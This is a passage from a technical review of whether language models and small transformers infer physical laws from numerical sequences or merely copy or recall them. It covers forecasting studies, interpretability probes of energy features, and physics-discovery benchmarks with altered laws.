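Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, tested LLaMA-2, an open language model from 2023, mostly using its 13-billion-parameter version. They wrote each series as about 1,000 short numbers and gave the model no instructions. They then compared the probabilities it assigned to each possible next value with the true probabilities.

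Their systems included random four-state Markov chains, Brownian motion (a random walk), the Lorenz equations for convection in the atmosphere, and the logistic map, a simple model of population growth:

$$x_{t+1} = 3.9\,x_t(1 - x_t).$$

For most systems, the error fell roughly as a power of the number of values the model had received (the context length). For Brownian motion and a related process used to model share prices, the error levelled off after about 100 steps. Liu and colleagues attribute this to both processes continually moving into new ranges of values.

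The model also learned the spread of possible next values as well as their average. In one version of the logistic map, a small random disturbance changes $x_t$ before each step. The step multiplies that disturbance by the map's slope, $3.9(1 - 2x_t)$, which is about 3.1 at $x_t = 0.1$ and zero at $x_t = 0.5$. The spread of the model's predictions followed this pattern.

Liu and colleagues compared LLaMA-2 with simple methods fitted to the same data. For Markov chains, they used a unigram model, which counts how often each state occurs, and a bigram model, which counts how often one state follows another. For the noisy logistic map, they used a linear formula and a small neural network, both predicting the next value from the current one. LLaMA-2's error fell much as the errors of the bigram model and the neural network did. With long contexts, LLaMA-2 outperformed the network, even though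 the network was given the shape of the noise in advance.

The model is very unlikely to have memorised the sequences, because a thousand three-digit values can form about $10^{3000}$ sequences and the training text contained only about $10^{12}$ tokens. But the logistic map and the Lorenz equations are textbook systems, and Liu and colleagues used the standard constants for the Lorenz equations. The Markov chains are better evidence of inference because their transition tables were new. However, the chains were small, and even the 70-billion-parameter version improved little with longer contexts on chains with nine or more states.

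A follow-up study used standard equations with random starting conditions. Bao, Boullé and colleagues (2025), in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics*, gave Llama-3 models successive snapshots of a quantity that varies along a line, such as the composition of a metal alloy. The error in predicting the next snapshot fell roughly in proportion to one over the number of time steps. With ten or more steps, the 8-billion-parameter model matched or beat two simple numerical solvers that used the equation. However, the snapshots always covered the same total time, so more steps also meant smaller changes between them, and repeating the last snapshot would give an error that shrinks at about the same rate. The team chose steps large enough that repeating the last snapshot would be inaccurate, which makes the comparison with the solvers better evidence than the falling error.

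### Copying from the context

A forecaster can also do well by copying from earlier in the sequence. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, wrote a short program that finds the earlier stretch most similar to the last few values and copies the values that followed it. If the program reaches the end of the context, it repeats the copied section.

They used 135 published chaotic systems to compare the program with models trained to forecast many kinds of time series. Each forecaster received 512 values. The table shows how long the forecasts stayed close to the truth, measured in Lyapunov times. One Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

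| Forecaster | 0.1% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Copying program | 2.17 | 1.04 |
| Chronos | 1.68 | 0.89 |
| TimesFM | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| Time-MoE | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.79 | 0.71 |

The copying program was the most accurate at both noise levels and needed about a millionth of the computing power of Chronos. Chronos often copies too, which probably explains why it came second. Several other models' forecasts soon drifted towards the average value. Zhang and Gilpin say that a forecaster that can't beat copying has arguably failed to learn the physics.

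Copying also explains much of the power law in Liu and colleagues' results, because a longer context is more likely to contain a close match. If a system's states fill a region of dimension $d$, the distance to the nearest match shrinks in proportion to $L^{-1/d}$, where $L$ is the context length. In a two-dimensional region, four times as much context halves the distance, and the error in the next value falls with it. Zhang and Gilpin confirmed that the rate of improvement depends strongly on the dimension. A steady fall in error as context grows is therefore not enough to show that a model has inferred a law.

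Copying does not explain every result. Chronos beat the copying program when the context was short, so it must also use another method, perhaps continuing the local trend. Zhang and Gilpin also do not explain the results on random Markov chains, where LLaMA-2 produced accurate probabilities for all four possible next states. Copying what followed one earlier state would give only a single guess. Copying also fails on the matrix example. The closest earlier value to −0.91 is 1.3, which was followed by −0.91, so the program would answer −0.91 instead of −1.859.

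Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, object that copying can never reproduce real chaos, because a copied forecast eventually repeats itself and a chaotic system does not. They simplified an existing forecaster, DynaMix, until only two adjustable numbers remained. In its simplest form it has one, $\alpha$:

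$$z_{t+1} = c_{s+1} + \alpha\,(z_t - c_s).$$

Here $z_t$ is the current state, $c_s$ is the closest state in the context and $c_{s+1}$ is the state that followed $c_s$. With $\alpha = 0$, the method only copies from the context. Otherwise the forecast keeps part of the gap between $z_t$ and $c_s$, and can become chaotic if that gap can grow. When the team fitted the parameters to minimise the error one step ahead, the method often reduced to copying. Fitting them to the system's long-term behaviour avoided this.

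Zhang and Gilpin had already acknowledged that forecasts made by copying repeat themselves, but noted that a longer context allows a longer cycle, which a finite test can struggle to distinguish from chaos. In their own long forecasts, copying reproduced the differences in dimension between systems better than DynaMix did, while DynaMix did better on the rate at which nearby paths separate. Neither result depends on an inferred equation. Hemmer and colleagues' method competes with much larger forecasters by looking up neighbours in the context, so even realistic long-term behaviour is weak evidence that a model has found the law.

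### Trained on one system, tested on another

A model trained from scratch on a single system cannot have memorised a different one. In *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026) used this fact to study forecasting. They trained a very small, two-layer transformer on one variable of one system, then gave it up to 512 values from another system without retraining it. They repeated this with 100 randomly chosen pairs of systems from a database of published equations. The transformers predicted the unfamiliar systems better than simple baselines such as always predicting the average.

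The team proposes that the transformer first uses several recent values to make up for variables missing from its input. For example, two successive positions of a pendulum show which way it is swinging, while a single position does not. Takens proved that $2d + 1$ successive values are enough for a system whose states fill a region of dimension $d$.

To test this, the researchers used a set of equations called Lorenz-96, which can have any number of variables, and varied that number from 3 to 25. For each version, they built tables that predict the next value from the last $k$ values and found the $k$ that best matched the transformer's behaviour. The best $k$ rose in proportion to the system's dimension, although the transformer received only one variable each time. A measure of how many independent patterns its attention used also rose. (Attention is the part of a transformer that determines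 how much each earlier value influences the next prediction.)

The second step is to estimate a transfer operator, a table of the probabilities of moving from each region of possible states to every other region. The researchers reconstructed the table implied by the transformer's predictions and compared it with one calculated from all the system's variables. The two tables closely matched in their leading eigenvalues, which describe how slowly the main patterns fade, and in the regions where the system tends to linger.

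The effect of context length fits this account too. If a state has $M$ possible successors and appears $N$ times in the context, counting what followed it gives an expected error of about

$$\frac{M-1}{2N},$$

where the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. With four successors, the error is 0.05 after 30 visits and 0.005 after 300. Visits increase in proportion to the context, so the error should fall as one over its length. The transformers' error in the long-run distribution of states followed this pattern.

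These results agree with the proposed mechanism, but the team did not disable the mechanism to see whether the forecasts got worse. The transformers also kept a prior from training. Their errors were larger when the new system differed more from the training system, with a correlation of 0.72.

Bao, Lai and Gilpin describe this strategy as going beyond copying, and it does use more of the evidence. If one state was followed by B three times and by C once, copying selects a single case, while counting gives B a probability of 75%. An accurate table of these probabilities is the law of a Markov chain, but for a system governed by a formula, the table only records past transitions and has no entry for a state that never appeared.

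### Estimating hidden states in random linear systems

Copying is a poor explanation for results in which similar stretches rarely recur. Akram and Vikalo (2024), in *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, trained transformers on systems with a random matrix $F$, a hidden state $x_t$ and noisy measurements $y_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = F x_t + \text{noise}, \qquad y_t = h_t x_t + \text{noise}.$$

The vector $h_t$ determines which mixture of the hidden numbers is measured at each step. The program draws a new vector every time, so an earlier measurement is a poor prediction of the next. It also shows each vector to the transformer.

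The standard solution is the Kalman filter, which predicts the hidden state from the known equations and corrects the prediction after each measurement. Akram and Vikalo measured how far the transformer's predictions were from those of the Kalman filter and several simpler methods. The transformer sometimes behaved like a simple regression method when the context was short, but its predictions came close to the Kalman filter's with longer contexts, up to 40 measurements. Withholding the amount of noise from the transformer made little difference.

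When the prompt also omitted $F$, the transformer came close to a Kalman filter that was given $F$ if the hidden state had two numbers, but did much worse if it had eight. The limited evidence may explain this more than the model does. Akram and Vikalo drew their $8 \times 8$ matrices in two ways, which leave 29 or 36 numbers free to vary, nearly as many as there were noisy measurements. With two hidden numbers, only two or three are free.

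*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) separates inference from copying more directly. During training, a transformer gradually learned to predict unfamiliar linear systems, approaching the accuracy of the best-fitting linear rule. Later in training, it suddenly became able to recall an earlier sequence when that sequence came up again. The two skills therefore seem at least partly distinct.

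Cole and colleagues prove that a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the sequence length $T$ can predict random linear systems with an error of about $\log(T)/T$, close to that of least squares. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. A broad class of simplified one-layer transformers cannot reach this error, however long the sequence.

Training on many systems from the same generator had, in effect, taught the transformers in these experiments that the law was linear. They had to infer only its coefficients from the evidence and, as in Gravity-Bench, did not have to search for a law of unknown form.

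### Panda and twenty thousand chaotic systems

Panda extends this kind of training to nonlinear systems. Lai and colleagues generated about 20,000 chaotic systems by the recombination described above and trained a transformer with 21 million parameters on them. They held out 20 of the original 129 systems and all systems generated from them, which left about 9,300 unfamiliar systems for testing. Panda predicted these more accurately than Chronos, TimesFM, Time-MoE and DynaMix. It also outperformed a version of Chronos further trained on Panda's data, so the data alone cannot explain the advantage.

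Training on more systems improved Panda's predictions for unfamiliar systems more than training on more examples of each one. Lai and colleagues kept the total amount of data fixed and compared training sets that ranged from about 156 systems with 128 starting points each to 20,000 systems with one each. Errors on unfamiliar systems fell as the number of training systems rose, which suggests that Panda learned something that applies across many equations.

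Panda's advantage over Chronos faded in long forecasts. Lai and colleagues compared the states each forecast visited with those of the true system, using a measure on which lower is better. After 512 steps, Panda scored 3.93 and the best version of Chronos 4.72. After 3,584 steps, Panda scored 6.39 and Chronos 6.05. Panda eventually drifts towards the average, while Chronos continues to copy plausible stretches from the context.

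Lai and colleagues designed Panda for short-term accuracy partly because forecasters that read one value at a time tend to copy. They also found that its attention often reaches far back into the context. This suggests that Panda does more than extend the last few values, but it doesn't rule out copying, because a copying program also uses values from far back. A direct comparison would help, but neither the main results for Panda nor Zhang and Gilpin's tests include both Panda and the copying program.

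### From a forecast to a law

A model that succeeds on an unfamiliar system has extracted something useful from the numbers in its prompt, but an examiner has to ask about states unlike those in the context to find out whether it has inferred the law. In the logistic map, for example, the noise-free sequence stays between about 0.095 and 0.975 after its first few steps. The formula gives 0.185 as the value after 0.05, which lies outside that range. A program that copies whatever followed the nearest value in the context, about 0.095, predicts 0.34, and a table of counted transitions has no entry for 0.05.

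Liu and colleagues did not run such a test. They considered placing a range of chosen values at the end of a sequence to map the rule LLaMA-2 had learned, but noted that this would make the sequence incorrect. The accurate forecasts they reported therefore cover only states that the system reached by itself.

Models can also struggle to predict changes in a system's behaviour. In *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026), the model Panda accurately forecast several cycles of a simulated food chain, both when the system was safe and when it was heading for collapse, but it could not reliably detect the collapse in the long term. Zhang and Gilpin recommend testing abilities of this kind, such as predicting regimes that the context does not contain or inferring parameters that the model cannot observe.

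The forecasters in these studies also had to produce numbers directly, without running code or writing out their reasoning. A leading agent of late 2026 could fit the two coefficients in the matrix example with a few lines of Python. If it then reported the recurrence $x_{t+2} = 1.3\,x_{t+1} - 0.52\,x_t$, the examiner could check the rule itself instead of inferring it from the forecasts.

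## Energy features inside language models, and what a changed conservation law would show

A model can forecast accurately by copying as well as by using physics, so some researchers look inside the model while it forecasts. In *Uncovering Emergent Physics Representations Learned In-Context by Large Language Models*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) searched a language model for internal signals that follow the energy of a physical system. Energy is a natural target because isolated mechanical systems conserve it.

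### Energy signals in Qwen3

A transformer represents each piece of its input as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates in a series of blocks. A single activation usually takes part in representing several unrelated things, so reading activations one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites the list $h$ as a combination of learned patterns. It calculates a strength for each pattern and then rebuilds the list from those strengths:

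$$c = \max(0,\ W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d c + b_d.$$

Training rewards an accurate copy $\hat h$ and penalises the sum of the strengths $c$, so only a few patterns are active at once. Researchers call these patterns features and hope that each one represents a single recognisable thing.

Song and colleagues studied the open language model Qwen3 on two simulated systems. One has three masses in a line, joined by two springs. The other has three hanging masses with springs between neighbours, and its motion can be chaotic. The team chose the masses, the springs' properties and the starting conditions at random. Qwen3 received between 64 and 1,024 past values of one quantity, such as the position of the first mass, and had to forecast the next 32 without any instructions. Its errors generally fell as it received more past values.

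The team then trained 85 sparse autoencoders, one for each combination of 17 depths in the model and five context lengths. Each had 10,240 features. The 100 features that correlated best with total, kinetic or potential energy had clearly higher correlations than the 100 that correlated best with a list of random values. The correlations were weak in the earliest blocks and rose sharply towards the middle of the model. For the masses in a line, correlations also rose with longer contexts.

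A second check covered the 1% of features that best matched total energy. Within this group, the features that matched total energy more closely also tended to be better matches for kinetic and potential energy. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the features represent energy itself rather than matching its values by coincidence. But total energy is the sum of kinetic and potential energy, so a feature's covariance with the total is exactly the sum of its covariances with the two parts. This guarantees some agreement, whatever the feature represents.

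The random values were also a weak baseline. Their correlations fell steadily with longer contexts, as they would if the team drew a new value at every time step. Total energy stays constant throughout a trajectory, so any feature that differs between trajectories could correlate with it. A stricter baseline would use one fixed random number for each trajectory.

### What the features might track

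Qwen3 could not have calculated the true total energy from its prompt. Doubling all the masses and spring stiffnesses doubles the energy but leaves the motion unchanged. The prompt also contained the motion of only one mass, along one direction. The team rescaled every series before the model received it. By the study's formula, the lowest value in a series becomes about 0.23 and the highest about 1, so a swing of one metre and a swing of ten metres look the same.

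The features must therefore have tracked something that survives this treatment. There are at least three possibilities. Qwen3 may have inferred from the numbers that some combination of them stays constant, which would be in-context physical inference. It may have recognised a spring or a pendulum and activated what it had learned about energy from textbooks. Or the features may track something simpler, such as how far the mass is from the middle of its swing, which is closely related to potential energy. Frequency is another such quantity, because stiffer springs store more energy for the same stretch and also vibrate faster. In systems that roughly follow textbook laws, the features would correlate with energy in all three cases.

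Song and colleagues also tested whether the features matter for the forecast. They set the top 1% of energy-correlated features to zero in the four blocks with the highest average correlations and let the model continue. The forecasts got worse, and for the hanging masses the damage was greater with longer contexts.

This kind of intervention is necessary because a signal can follow a quantity without affecting anything. A car's speedometer needle correlates almost perfectly with the car's speed, but holding the needle still does not slow the car. The study's intervention is incomplete, however, because the study reports no comparison in which the team removed an equal number of other features. Deleting about 100 active features might harm a forecast whatever they represent. Replacing a feature's value is more informative than deleting the feature. If the feature represents energy and the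 model uses it, a higher value should produce a forecast that fits a system with more energy, while general damage would only make the forecast worse.

The study's supplement describes a further test on the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. In this test, the model is given the true positions of two masses while it forecasts the third, so it has more of the information that energy depends on. The team ranks activations by their correlation with energy and, separately, with simpler quantities such as squared displacement. It then estimates how strongly a tiny change in each activation would affect the probability of the forecast digits. Including the simpler quantities is an improvement because it allows a direct comparison with energy. The estimate holds only for very small changes, so it can suggest where to intervene but cannot replace the intervention.

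### A spring with a different energy

An altered law could separate explanations that agree for an ordinary spring. The example below is an illustration, not a published experiment. Physicists often describe a system by its Hamiltonian $H$, which expresses the energy in terms of position $x$ and momentum $p$ and also determines the motion:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial x}.$$

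For an ordinary spring with a mass and stiffness of 1, $H = p^2/2 + x^2/2$, and the velocity $v$ equals $p$. Suppose the momentum term becomes $p^4/4$:

$$H = \frac{p^4}{4} + \frac{x^2}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = p^3, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -x.$$

The new $H$ stays constant, because $dH/dt = p^3(-x) + x\,p^3 = 0$. Since $|p| = |v|^{1/3}$, an observer who measures only position and velocity can write the conserved quantity as

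$$H = \frac{|v|^{4/3}}{4} + \frac{x^2}{2}.$$

The textbook energy does not stay constant. The acceleration is $3p^2\,dp/dt = -3|v|^{2/3}x$, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{v^2}{2} + \frac{x^2}{2}\right) = xv\left(1 - 3|v|^{2/3}\right),$$

which is zero only at isolated moments. If the object starts at rest at $x = 1$, the two quantities develop as follows:

| Position | Speed | Conserved quantity | Textbook energy |
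|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 1.36 | 0.5 | 1.04 |
| 0 | 1.68 | 0.5 | 1.41 |

A feature that tracks the textbook energy would therefore nearly triple in value each time the object passes the centre, while one that tracks the conserved quantity would stay constant.

Even if a feature stayed constant, it might not represent energy, because the size of the swings is also constant. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) describes a network that learned to output a value that stays the same along each trajectory. For both a pendulum and a mass on a spring, this value had almost no correlation with the true energy ($R^2$ below 0.001, where 1 is a perfect match). The network learned the energy only when its training also included a small term that tied the output to the true energy at the start.

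A sudden kick would separate energy from swing size. Suppose a push raises the object's speed from 1.68 to 3 as it passes the centre. The conserved quantity jumps to $3^{4/3}/4 \approx 1.08$, so the next swing will reach $x = \sqrt{2 \times 1.08} \approx 1.47$. But until the object passes $x = 1$, its largest displacement so far is still 1.

| What the feature tracks | During an ordinary swing | Just after the kick |
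|---|---|---|
| Conserved quantity inferred from the data | Stays at 0.5 | Jumps from 0.5 to 1.08 |
| Textbook energy | Varies between about 0.5 and 1.41 | Jumps from 1.41 to 4.5 |
| Largest displacement so far | Stays at 1 | Still 1 |

The prompt would need swings of several sizes. A model that assumed an ordinary spring could adjust the stiffness to 2.83, which makes the textbook energy equal at the centre and ends of a swing of size 1. Between those points, the energy would vary by only 15%, which noise could hide. With the same stiffness, the textbook energy for a swing of size 4 would be four times as large at the centre as at the ends. The examiner would also have to show positions and velocities together on one fixed scale, because rescaling each series separately would remove the differences the test depends on.

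A feature might behave exactly like the conserved quantity and still play no part in the forecast. The last step would be to replace the feature's value with its value from a larger swing and check whether the predicted swings get larger.

No published study appears to have run this kind of test on a language model's features. In the closest study, *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* (2026), Wang, Wei and colleagues tested purpose-built simulators. They trained networks on three bodies that attract one another, then made the strength of gravity, $G$, negative, so that the bodies should repel. A network designed to conserve a learned energy remained stable for 2,000 steps, 100 times the length of its training sequences, but still moved the bodies as if they attracted one another. A second version calculated the force as $G$ multiplied by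 a learned function, and it followed the repulsive law at all three negative values tested.

The second network's designers had built in the rule that changing the sign of $G$ reverses the force, so the network did not infer repulsion from evidence. The first result bears more directly on energy features, because it shows that a network can conserve an energy and still apply the old law when the law changes. The energy it conserves may also differ from the true energy, which had drifted by about 710% after 2,000 steps in the first network's simulations.

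### Stored quantities and used quantities

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, tested directly whether trained networks use the energy they store. They trained a small network to predict the next state of a pendulum from its current angle and velocity. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations, recovered the pendulum's energy almost perfectly. The weights define a direction $\hat u$ in the space of activations. Liao and Cao then took the activations $h$ for one state and replaced only the part along $\hat u$ with the part from a donor state that had a different energy:

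$$h' = h + \hat u\,\bigl(\hat u\cdot h_{\text{donor}} - \hat u\cdot h\bigr).$$

If the network used this signal, its output should change with the donor's energy. The correlation $\tau$ measures this. It is near 0 if the swap has no systematic effect and near 1 if the output follows the donor. For comparison, the researchers trained a new output on the same frozen activations to predict a quantity that depends on energy, such as the pendulum's maximum angle.

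| System | Match between probe and true quantity ($R^2$) | $\tau$ for the next state | $\tau$ for the energy-related output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Planet under an inverse-square force | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Networks that read a window of past states | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Poseidon-B, a large pretrained model of fluids | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

The networks stored the energy but did not measurably use it to predict the next state. Energy adds no information to that prediction because a pendulum's current angle and velocity already determine what it does next. The probe succeeds because energy is a function of the angle and velocity, which the network has to represent anyway.

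Liao and Cao conclude that the training objective decides whether a model uses a conserved quantity, but the pendulum result supports a narrower claim. An output trained to report an energy-related quantity will naturally depend on the energy signal, so the last column mainly confirms that the swap can detect use when it occurs. The swap could also miss some use, because a network may hold several copies of the same information and the basic test overwrites only one. Liao and Cao made this less likely by replacing up to 16 directions at once, which still had no effect on next-state predictions.

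In one example, twelve models all stored the relevant quantity perfectly according to a probe, but six of them relied on a misleading shortcut in the training data. Under new conditions, those six averaged 14% accuracy, while the others reached 100%. Unlike the probe, the swap test separated the two groups. The reported correlation of 0.97 between the swap measure and accuracy sounds more precise than it is, since the models form two groups with little in between.

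These networks were much smaller than Qwen3, and most received the full state of the system. A language model that receives only one position at a time has to reconstruct the rest of the state, so energy might be more useful to it. The networks that read a window of past states are the closest comparison, and they did not use energy.

An older study shows how a model can conserve energy without calculating it. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers on a mass on a spring. The exact rule for moving such a system forward by a time $\Delta t$ is a multiplication by a matrix:

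$$\begin{pmatrix} x_{n+1} \\ v_{n+1} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\omega\Delta t & \frac{1}{\omega}\sin\omega\Delta t \\ -\omega\sin\omega\Delta t & \cos\omega\Delta t \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x_n \\ v_n \end{pmatrix}.$$

The spring's frequency sets $\omega$. Multiplying by the matrix leaves $v^2 + \omega^2 x^2$ unchanged, and this quantity is proportional to the energy. A transformer that applied the matrix would keep the energy constant without ever representing it.

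Kantamneni and colleagues searched the transformers' activations for the matrix and for the intermediate values of two approximate methods. Probes found all three. But when the team built artificial activations from the matrix alone, probes also found signs of the other two methods, so those signs were probably by-products. Intervening on the activations gave stronger evidence. When the team replaced a set of activations with values calculated from the matrix, 18 of the 25 transformers still predicted better than a simple guess. When the team calculated the replacement values using a different time step, the best transformers' predictions shifted accordingly. The evidence was much weaker for springs with friction, and the study used only tiny transformers and noise-free data.

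Later work extends this approach to other laws. In *LAWFUL*, Chen, Parker and Arora (2026) developed a framework for checking whether a network uses a law internally and over what range of conditions. They applied it to the Doppler effect in a transformer that converts recorded body movements into radar signals.

### The orbit model and its critics

The same distinction applies to the dispute over Vafa and colleagues' planetary model, which predicted orbits almost perfectly but produced nonsensical force laws. They considered whether the masses in their solar systems were too unequal, since a planet barely moves its star. A new transformer trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses did no better. Its force estimates led to the formula $F \propto m_1 e^{-r}$, which falls off exponentially with distance and does not depend on the second mass.

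Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest why. They took models trained to predict legal moves and trained them further to output the whole board. The models often placed pieces wrongly, but in ways that left the set of legal next moves unchanged. Training on the next step seems to have preserved little more than what is needed to predict it. Similarly, a model may be able to predict the next position of a planet on a regular ellipse just by continuing the curve.

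*From Kepler to Newton* attributes much of the orbit model's failure to how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, so the model had to learn which intervals were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and a model without accurate positions cannot calculate distances or forces. The study therefore trained new transformers on plain numbers and varied how many past positions they could use. A transformer that used 100 positions represented the shape of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998 and the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. A transformer that used only two represented the force better than the ellipse, with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 for the force.

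That reversal is close to unavoidable. For short time steps, the next position is roughly

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + (\Delta t)^2\,\mathbf{a},$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is the acceleration caused by gravity. A transformer with only two positions has no longer curve to continue, so it has to supply the last term to predict accurately. A probe can then recover the force from the two inputs and the prediction. The result shows that a transformer can learn Newton's rule when nothing else will work. It also shows that good prediction did not favour that rule, because the transformers with longer contexts made more accurate forecasts.

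In a second reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) question the test itself, because training the orbit model further to output forces also changes the model. They repeated the orbit experiment and found that the further training made the later blocks discard speed and distance and rely on constants such as mass. When they left the model unchanged and used a linear probe, they recovered inverse-square behaviour with a correlation above 0.90. Methods that retrained the model could reduce the correlation to about 0.05. Retraining can also make a model seem to have learned more than it did. In a simulated supernova, it gave good estimates of internal energy even though the original model had failed to learn the dynamics.

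This reply weakens the claim that the orbit model contained nothing like Newton's law. It does less to show that the model used such a law, because Liao and Cao's pendulum network also passed a linear probe. Vafa and colleagues had already argued that a probe cannot show which of several readable quantities a model relies on. Their own question was whether the model would use Newtonian mechanics when it learned a new task from a few examples. A force signal that disappears during further training is weak evidence that it would.

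To test whether the original orbit model uses the force, an examiner could replace the force signal for one planet with the signal for an identical planet at twice the distance, where gravity is a quarter as strong. If the model calculates motion as Newton did, the last term in the equation above should shrink to a quarter of its size and the predicted path should bend less. If the model only continues an ellipse, the path should hardly change.

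## How much memory the altered laws remove

In a comparison of benchmarks, Zheng and colleagues list NewtonBench among those that fully prevent memorisation. A model could not have memorised the exact answers, at least when the benchmark was new. But it can still remember the real law behind an altered one, an alternative law that physicists have already studied, or the benchmark itself once its laws are public, and each of these needs a separate control.

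### Four things a model may remember

Researchers can test whether a model remembers the exact answer by withholding the observations. Without them, models scored up to 35.1% on LSR-Transform and zero on NewtonBench. A model that gives the correct formula without data may not have memorized it from a particular text, though, because common formulas are also easy to guess.

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, separate these two sources. For a text that begins with $p$ and continues with $s$, they calculate

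$$\frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)},$$

where $P(s \mid p)$ is the probability that the model continues $p$ with $s$, and $P(s)$ is the average probability of $s$ after many unrelated beginnings. They count $s$ as memorised only if it is likely after $p$ and much less likely elsewhere. In tests on two families of open models, 55–90% of the sequences that earlier definitions labelled as memorised failed this criterion. The ratio is cheap to compute, but the team checked it against a more direct method, retraining a model without the text, on only 50 passages and a small model. The correlation was 0.71.

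The same ratio could help with formulas. Suppose a model gives the inverse-square law a probability of 0.6 on a question about gravity and an average of 0.2 on other physics questions. The ratio is 3, which suggests a popular formula. If the model instead gave 0.6 to $(m_1+m_2)^2/r^{1.5}$, which it would otherwise write once in 10,000 answers, the ratio would be 6,000, and the most likely source would be the NewtonBench paper. The examiner needs access to the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their leading models.

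Recall is harder to rule out when physicists have already considered the altered law. At least seven of the 11 public worlds in DiscoverPhysics take their names from existing ideas, including dark matter, the expansion of the universe and the ether that 19th-century physicists thought filled space. The screened force comes from the Yukawa potential, a textbook formula from nuclear physics. Another world has a small hidden dimension, so the force follows $1/r^2$ at short range and $1/r$ at long range. Wiemann and Smith acknowledge that their worlds are unusual rather than novel.

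A model that has learned such a law still has to recognise that it applies. In one run in the hidden-dimension world, the open model gpt-oss-120b proposed an ordinary inverse-square force and a nonexistent drag. In the expanding world, Claude Opus 4.7 combined an attraction of $8/r$ with a repulsion of $0.05r$ and got full marks. It never mentioned cosmic expansion, so it may have built the law from the data, although it could have recognised the pattern without naming it.

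The table lists the main controls in each design. A dash means that there is no clear control.

| Test | Exact answer | Real law, then adjusted | Known alternative | Published benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSR-Transform | Filter based on one small model | — | — | — |
| NewtonBench | Altered laws; 0% without data | — | — | Request not to train on it |
| DiscoverPhysics | Unnamed laws, but no run without data | Agent must find the relevant quantities | — | 11 private worlds |
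| LongChang | Claims need support from recorded experiments | Same evidence check | Many invented rules | Program that creates new scenes |
| Zhang's worlds | Ban on textbook terms | Same ban | None in Aristotle's world | — |
| SciGame | Runs without data | Matched real and altered versions | — | Program that adds newer papers |
| SciLaws-Bench | Recall audit | Separate credit for the added terms | — | — |
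| Random matrices and Markov chains | New random law | No real law to adjust | General expectations remain | New law for each test |

LongChang's evidence check is a useful control because a model can't pass it with only a correct guess from memory. Most of the other tests lack such a control.

### Adjusting a known law

An agent that knows it is studying gravity in NewtonBench already knows most of the easy law $m_1m_2/r^{1.5}$ and only has to measure the exponent. The run without data cannot detect this advantage, but the recall audit in SciLaws-Bench suggests that it exists, because models recovered the published part of a law more often when they could recall it. If so, a high score on the easy laws measures curve fitting more than inference.

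The argument for letting models adjust laws they remember is that scientists rarely start from nothing either. A physicist who suspects that gravity behaves differently over long distances can add a factor to Newton's law and test the result. Shojaee and colleagues cite language models' scientific knowledge as a reason to use them to find equations. A test that removed all of that knowledge would also remove much of what makes these models useful to scientists.

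Some altered laws also can't be found by simply adjusting the familiar law. In the hard gravity law, $(m_1+m_2)^2/r^{1.5}$, no single exponent on the first mass works. If the masses are equal, doubling the first multiplies the force by 2.25, which matches an exponent of 1.17. If the first mass is ten times the second, doubling it multiplies the force by 3.64, which matches an exponent of 1.87. The agent has to notice the mismatch and drop the assumption that the force depends on the product of the masses.

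In the direct setting, GPT-5 found 87.5% of the hard laws and GPT-4.1 found 1.4%. About half of the hard laws change only exponents. Even if GPT-5 found all of these, it must also have found about three quarters of the rest, so it was doing more than tuning exponents.

Knowing the original law well did not guarantee success. The models' average accuracy was 19.9% on altered versions of Hooke's law, which schoolchildren learn, and 18.1% on altered versions of the much more obscure Bose–Einstein distribution.

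Adjusting a known formula is part of the skill if the test is meant to show that a model can help physicists extend known laws. But it confounds a test of whether the model infers laws from evidence, so the examiner has to measure how much the starting formula contributed.

### Published laws as training data

The NewtonBench paper prints all 108 altered laws, and Zheng and colleagues planned to release all their code and data. They ask others not to train on the benchmark, but the published laws could still end up in a model's training data. Yu and colleagues used the same 12 areas of physics in November 2026, with 27 tasks in each, and a model trained in the year between the two studies could have had every answer in its training data.

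This would turn discovery into multiple choice. There are nine altered gravity laws. An agent that knew them could measure the force between two equal masses, double the distance, then return to the original distance and double the first mass:

| Effect of doubling the distance | Laws that remain | Effect of doubling the first mass under each |
|---|---|---|
| Force ÷ 2.83 | 3 | × 2, × 2.25 or × 4 |
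| Force ÷ 4 | 2 | × 2 or × 4 |
| Force ÷ 6.06 | 2 | × 2 or × 2.46 |
| Force × 4 | 2 | × 2.5 or × 4 |

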